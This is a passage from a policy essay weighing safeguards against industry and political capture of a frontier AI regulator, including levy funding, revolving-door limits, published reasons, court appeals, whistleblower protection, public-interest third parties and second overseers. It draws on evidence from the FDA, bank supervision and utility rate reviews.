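A legislature that sets a regulator's budget every year can use it to punish the regulator. A levy on the industry provides steadier funding. The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and by 2025 these made up over 70 per cent of its budget for human drugs. Its food safety work lacks comparable funding. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* proposes fees for all food safety reviews, partly because the FDA's food programme has struggled to do its job and recently lost 89 employees in federal cuts. Fees might not have saved those posts, since a president can order cuts at an agency however it is funded.

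The FDA's experience also shows how a levy can increase dependence on industry. Every five years the agency and the drug companies negotiate in private over how to use the fees, and send Congress a letter setting out their agreement. According to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, the law has required parallel meetings with patients, consumers and other members of the public since 2003, but these are separate from the negotiations.

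Congress introduced the fees to speed up reviews, and the agreements set performance goals for the agency. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* warns that this pressures the FDA to decide quickly, and cites research suggesting that the repeated negotiations have led the agency to accept weaker evidence. Von Knebel likewise links the fees to faster approvals and to more drugs later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Neither trend proves capture, because faster approval also brings good medicines to patients sooner, which is what Congress wanted.

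Most of this danger comes from the negotiations and speed targets, which a levy doesn't require. Congress could write the formula for an AI levy into law, as Thomas proposes for computing providers, and revise it in public like any other tax.

### Limits on moving to industry

Requiring officials to wait before joining a company they regulated makes the promise of a job there less tempting. One study cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* found that 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs later worked or consulted for the industry.

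It is less clear how often such moves corrupt decisions. A study summarised by National Affairs found that companies seem to hire their regulators' former staff when they need to reduce risk, and found little direct evidence of favours in return. *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* traces the leniency of state bank examiners to concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money, and finds no support for the revolving door as an explanation.

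A waiting period also makes recruitment harder, as von Knebel notes. Suppose an engineer who could earn $1 million a year at an AI company takes a government job at $200,000. She would give up $3.2 million over four years of service, and an unpaid year of waiting would cost her another $1 million. Paying her government salary during that year would reduce the added cost to $800,000. A narrower rule could let her take a technical job immediately but bar her from dealing with her old agency. That would cost her much less, but a company could still tempt her with the job while she was a regulator.

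A ban on hiring people from the industry would do more harm than good, because few others know how to test frontier models. It is usually better to require new recruits to sell any shares they hold in AI companies and stay out of cases involving their former employer. A former Anthropic engineer could still examine other companies, though someone should check that she is not too hard on them.

### Publication

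Requiring a regulator to publish its findings and reasons guards against both industry and political control, because outsiders can see whether it treated similar companies alike. Peru's communications and energy regulators, for example, publish with their final decisions a table explaining why they accepted or rejected each comment.

Publication can also change how companies behave. The economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases in which the US workplace safety agency named employers with serious violations. He estimated that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. An AI regulator is unlikely to have an effect that large, because it would oversee only a few companies that are already under close public scrutiny.

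Writing reasons takes time, and officials who expect hostile readers may write cautiously. Publication also cannot reveal findings that officials never wrote down.

### Appeal to courts

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) consider a right of appeal to independent courts essential when regulators have wide discretion. This right protects a company from a president who wants to punish it and forces officials to support their decisions with evidence.

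Court review can make regulators cautious and slow. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that defeats in court during the 1970s helped push the American road safety agency from writing new standards for cars towards recalling faulty ones. Companies can also appeal when a regulator blocks a model, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm often cannot challenge an approval. This would give a regulator that wanted to avoid lawsuits a reason to approve too many models.

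Legislators could reduce both industry and political control by letting public interest groups challenge approvals and by letting emergency orders take effect immediately but expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extends them. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under a 14-day limit officials would have had to defend it before a judge to keep it in force that long.

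### Whistleblower protection

Employees often know what auditors and regulators have missed. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, while the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed 7 per cent. Most of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

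Rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. A reward based on recovered money would suit AI safety less well, because hiding a dangerous test result may not cost the government anything. A fixed payment from fines would be easier to adapt, though it might also attract weak or malicious claims.

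California's SB 53 bars large AI companies from retaliating against employees who assess catastrophic risks. The regulator's own staff need protection too, as Carmen Segarra's dismissal from the New York Fed suggests, and so do CAISI staff who might object if told to change a finding. But legal protection is of little use unless someone can rule on complaints. After Trump dismissed some of its members, the board that hears federal employees' appeals against unlawful treatment went several months without the quorum it needs to decide them.

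### A third party in the room

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a company and a regulator that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, with the company fixing problems voluntarily and the regulator overlooking technicalities, but that the same familiarity makes it safer for them to trade favours. Rotating staff makes corruption harder but also disrupts useful cooperation. A study of 96 Australian agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies relied less on prosecution when they regulated few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors dealt with those companies regularly, and when many inspectors came from the industry. A frontier AI supervisor would probably meet all three conditions.

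Their solution is "tripartism", which makes a public interest group the third party in regulation. The group would have three rights:

1. It receives all the information that the regulator has.
2. It takes part when the regulator and the company negotiate.
3. It can sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

In a factory, an elected union safety representative could accompany the inspector, read the report and go to court if the inspector left a dangerous machine running. In AI, a group could similarly read a new model's test results, hear the company ask the regulator to overlook a fault, and ask a judge to delay the release if the regulator agreed.

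A company that wants to hide the fault must now win over the group as well as the regulator. With each additional group, the company must spend more on a corrupt bargain but gains no more from it, and one refusal wastes whatever it has spent on the others. Ayres and Braithwaite also want rival groups to compete for the seat, so that a group that colludes with the company risks being exposed and replaced.

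A group might also be too strict. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that some "capture" is good for everyone, as when a regulator comes to care about a company's costs and stops making pointless demands. A zealous group could block such compromises. Ayres and Braithwaite expect groups to become more practical once they have real influence, because groups shut out of decisions tend to settle for symbolic victories. This is plausible, but they describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, objects that they underestimate the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence.

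The best evidence comes from electricity prices. In the United States, 33 states have created publicly funded consumer advocates, who see everything a utility files with its regulator, can challenge it at hearings and can appeal to the courts. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) examined 1,349 rate reviews between 1980 and 2007. Regulators in states with an advocate allowed utilities a return on equity 0.45 percentage points lower on average. That reduced the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, while a typical advocate's office cost only $1 million to $2 million a year.

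In a 2006 Illinois case, the utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11 per cent. A consumer group hired an expert who used a different method and argued for much less. The regulator allowed 10.045 per cent, less than the 10.19 per cent its own staff had recommended.

States that create advocates may favour consumers anyway, although Fremeth and colleagues tried to correct for this. A lower return may also harm the public by discouraging useful investment. But the study still shows that a small office with full access to the evidence can change what a regulator decides. An advocate may be especially useful where companies can influence regulators through politicians. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Power Play* describes a study in which utilities gave politicians an extra $45,000 a year and regulators then allowed the utilities about $4 million a year in additional returns.

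### How the third party can be captured

The FDA's advisory committees must include a consumer representative, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives. Few of them take money directly from drug companies, but many belong to organisations that do. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites estimates that 68 per cent of patient advocacy organisations receive donations from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and that 12 per cent get more than half of their money from industry. The FDA has paid much less attention to these indirect ties than to direct ones. Companies may donate to groups that already agree with them, so a donation does not prove that a group has changed its views. Either way, the people appointed to represent consumers and patients could be allies of the industry.

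A group overseeing AI might have similar conflicts. If its main donors were early investors in Anthropic, it might be strict with OpenAI and lenient with Anthropic. Public funding would avoid that problem, but a president who chose the group could pick one that always agreed with him. Legislators could instead set qualifications, require groups to disclose their donors, and choose the group by lot every few years from those that qualify.

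### A second overseer

Regulators can also check one another. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) find that when regulators may put their own interests before the public's, splitting tasks and monitoring among several of them can protect against capture, because each has less discretion to abuse. An official who knows only part of a company's business also cannot easily tell how much her silence is worth to it, so she may have to settle for a bribe small enough that any company would pay it.

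The earlier example of a $400 million finding shows how a second overseer helps. Only a fifth of what the company spent on favours reached the official, so honesty had to be worth at least $80 million to her. Suppose a separate body tests the same model and has a 75 per cent chance of finding and reporting the fault. The official's silence would then save the company money in only 25 per cent of cases, making it worth $100 million on average. At most a fifth of that would reach her, so the reward needed for honesty would fall to $20 million.

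Collusion would undo much of this gain. If both bodies found the fault and agreed to hide it, their joint silence would again be worth $400 million, and they could share favours worth $80 million, so each would need a $40 million reward to stay honest. If one person controlled both bodies, as a president controls two offices in the same department, the company would need to win over only that person, and the necessary reward would return to $80 million.

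Blurred responsibility can do as much harm as collusion. If a careful regulator has a 75 per cent chance of finding a fault, two working independently would both miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. But if each relaxed because it relied on the other, and its chance of finding the fault fell to 50 per cent, both would miss it 25 per cent of the time. The public would then be paying for two regulators and be no safer than with one careful regulator. Even hard-working regulators would miss the same faults if they used the same test.

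American banking offers some evidence, because federal and state examiners take turns supervising the same banks. *Inconsistent Regulators*, which found the federal examiners stricter, also found that banks report more bad loans and hold more capital under federal supervision, and that banks fail more often in states with more lenient examiners. The stricter examiners thus seem to expose problems, but state examiners partly reverse their work by raising banks' ratings more often. A second overseer is therefore most useful when the more lenient one cannot overrule the stricter one.

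For frontier AI, the two bodies should answer to different governments, or at least to different officials, use different tests, and file their findings before seeing each other's. For example, California could test models alongside a federal agency, and no president could dismiss California's testers. The law should also name one official who must decide how to respond to the findings, so that neither body can assume the other will act.

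### When safeguards conflict

After *Slaughter*, a levy may strengthen the president as well as the regulator. It frees an agency from Congress's annual control over its budget, but the president can still dismiss its leaders, so Congress would find it harder to restrain an agency that followed the president's wishes. A levy is safer if it expires after several years, though companies could bargain over it again at renewal.

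Secrecy helps keep dangerous findings from spreading but can also hide misconduct, so it conflicts with almost every other safeguard. Sharing secret evidence with a public interest group, a second overseer and a court makes misconduct harder to hide but increases the chance of a leak.

American surveillance law offers a partial solution. Since 2015, the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to call on outside lawyers with security clearances for independent arguments. An AI law could let a few cleared members of a public interest group read secret findings and say publicly whether the evidence supported the decision. The regulator could also publish a register of every decision, with the company, date, legal basis and outcome, even when the evidence must stay secret. A president could still revoke the clearances of people who embarrassed him, so a court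 should be able to review any revocation.

The table below sets the safeguards against the five conditions of credibility.

| Safeguard | Competence | Access and power to act | Independence from industry | Independence from partisan use | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms and party balance | Keeps experience on the board | Risks deadlock | Helps: more people to win over | Helps, but weak if a president can dismiss members | Exposes disagreements, but slows voters' control |
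| Levy funding | Pays for experts | Pays for testing | Hurts if companies negotiate the terms | Helps against budget cuts, not dismissals | Weakens the legislature's control |
| Limits on moving to industry | Hurts recruitment | Little effect | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |
| Published findings and reasons | Lets outsiders correct mistakes | May reveal dangerous details | Helps | Helps | Helps |
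| Appeal to courts | Forces officials to support decisions with evidence | Slows action | Helps if the public can challenge approvals | Helps | Helps |
| Whistleblower protection | Reveals what tests miss | Helps | Helps | Helps if it covers the regulator's staff | Helps |
| Public interest group | Adds another source of expertise | May delay decisions | Helps unless industry funds the group | Helps unless politicians choose the group | Helps |
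| Second overseer | Helps if it uses different tests | Adds cost and may cause delay | Helps unless the two collude | Helps unless one politician controls both | Hurts if nobody clearly has to decide |
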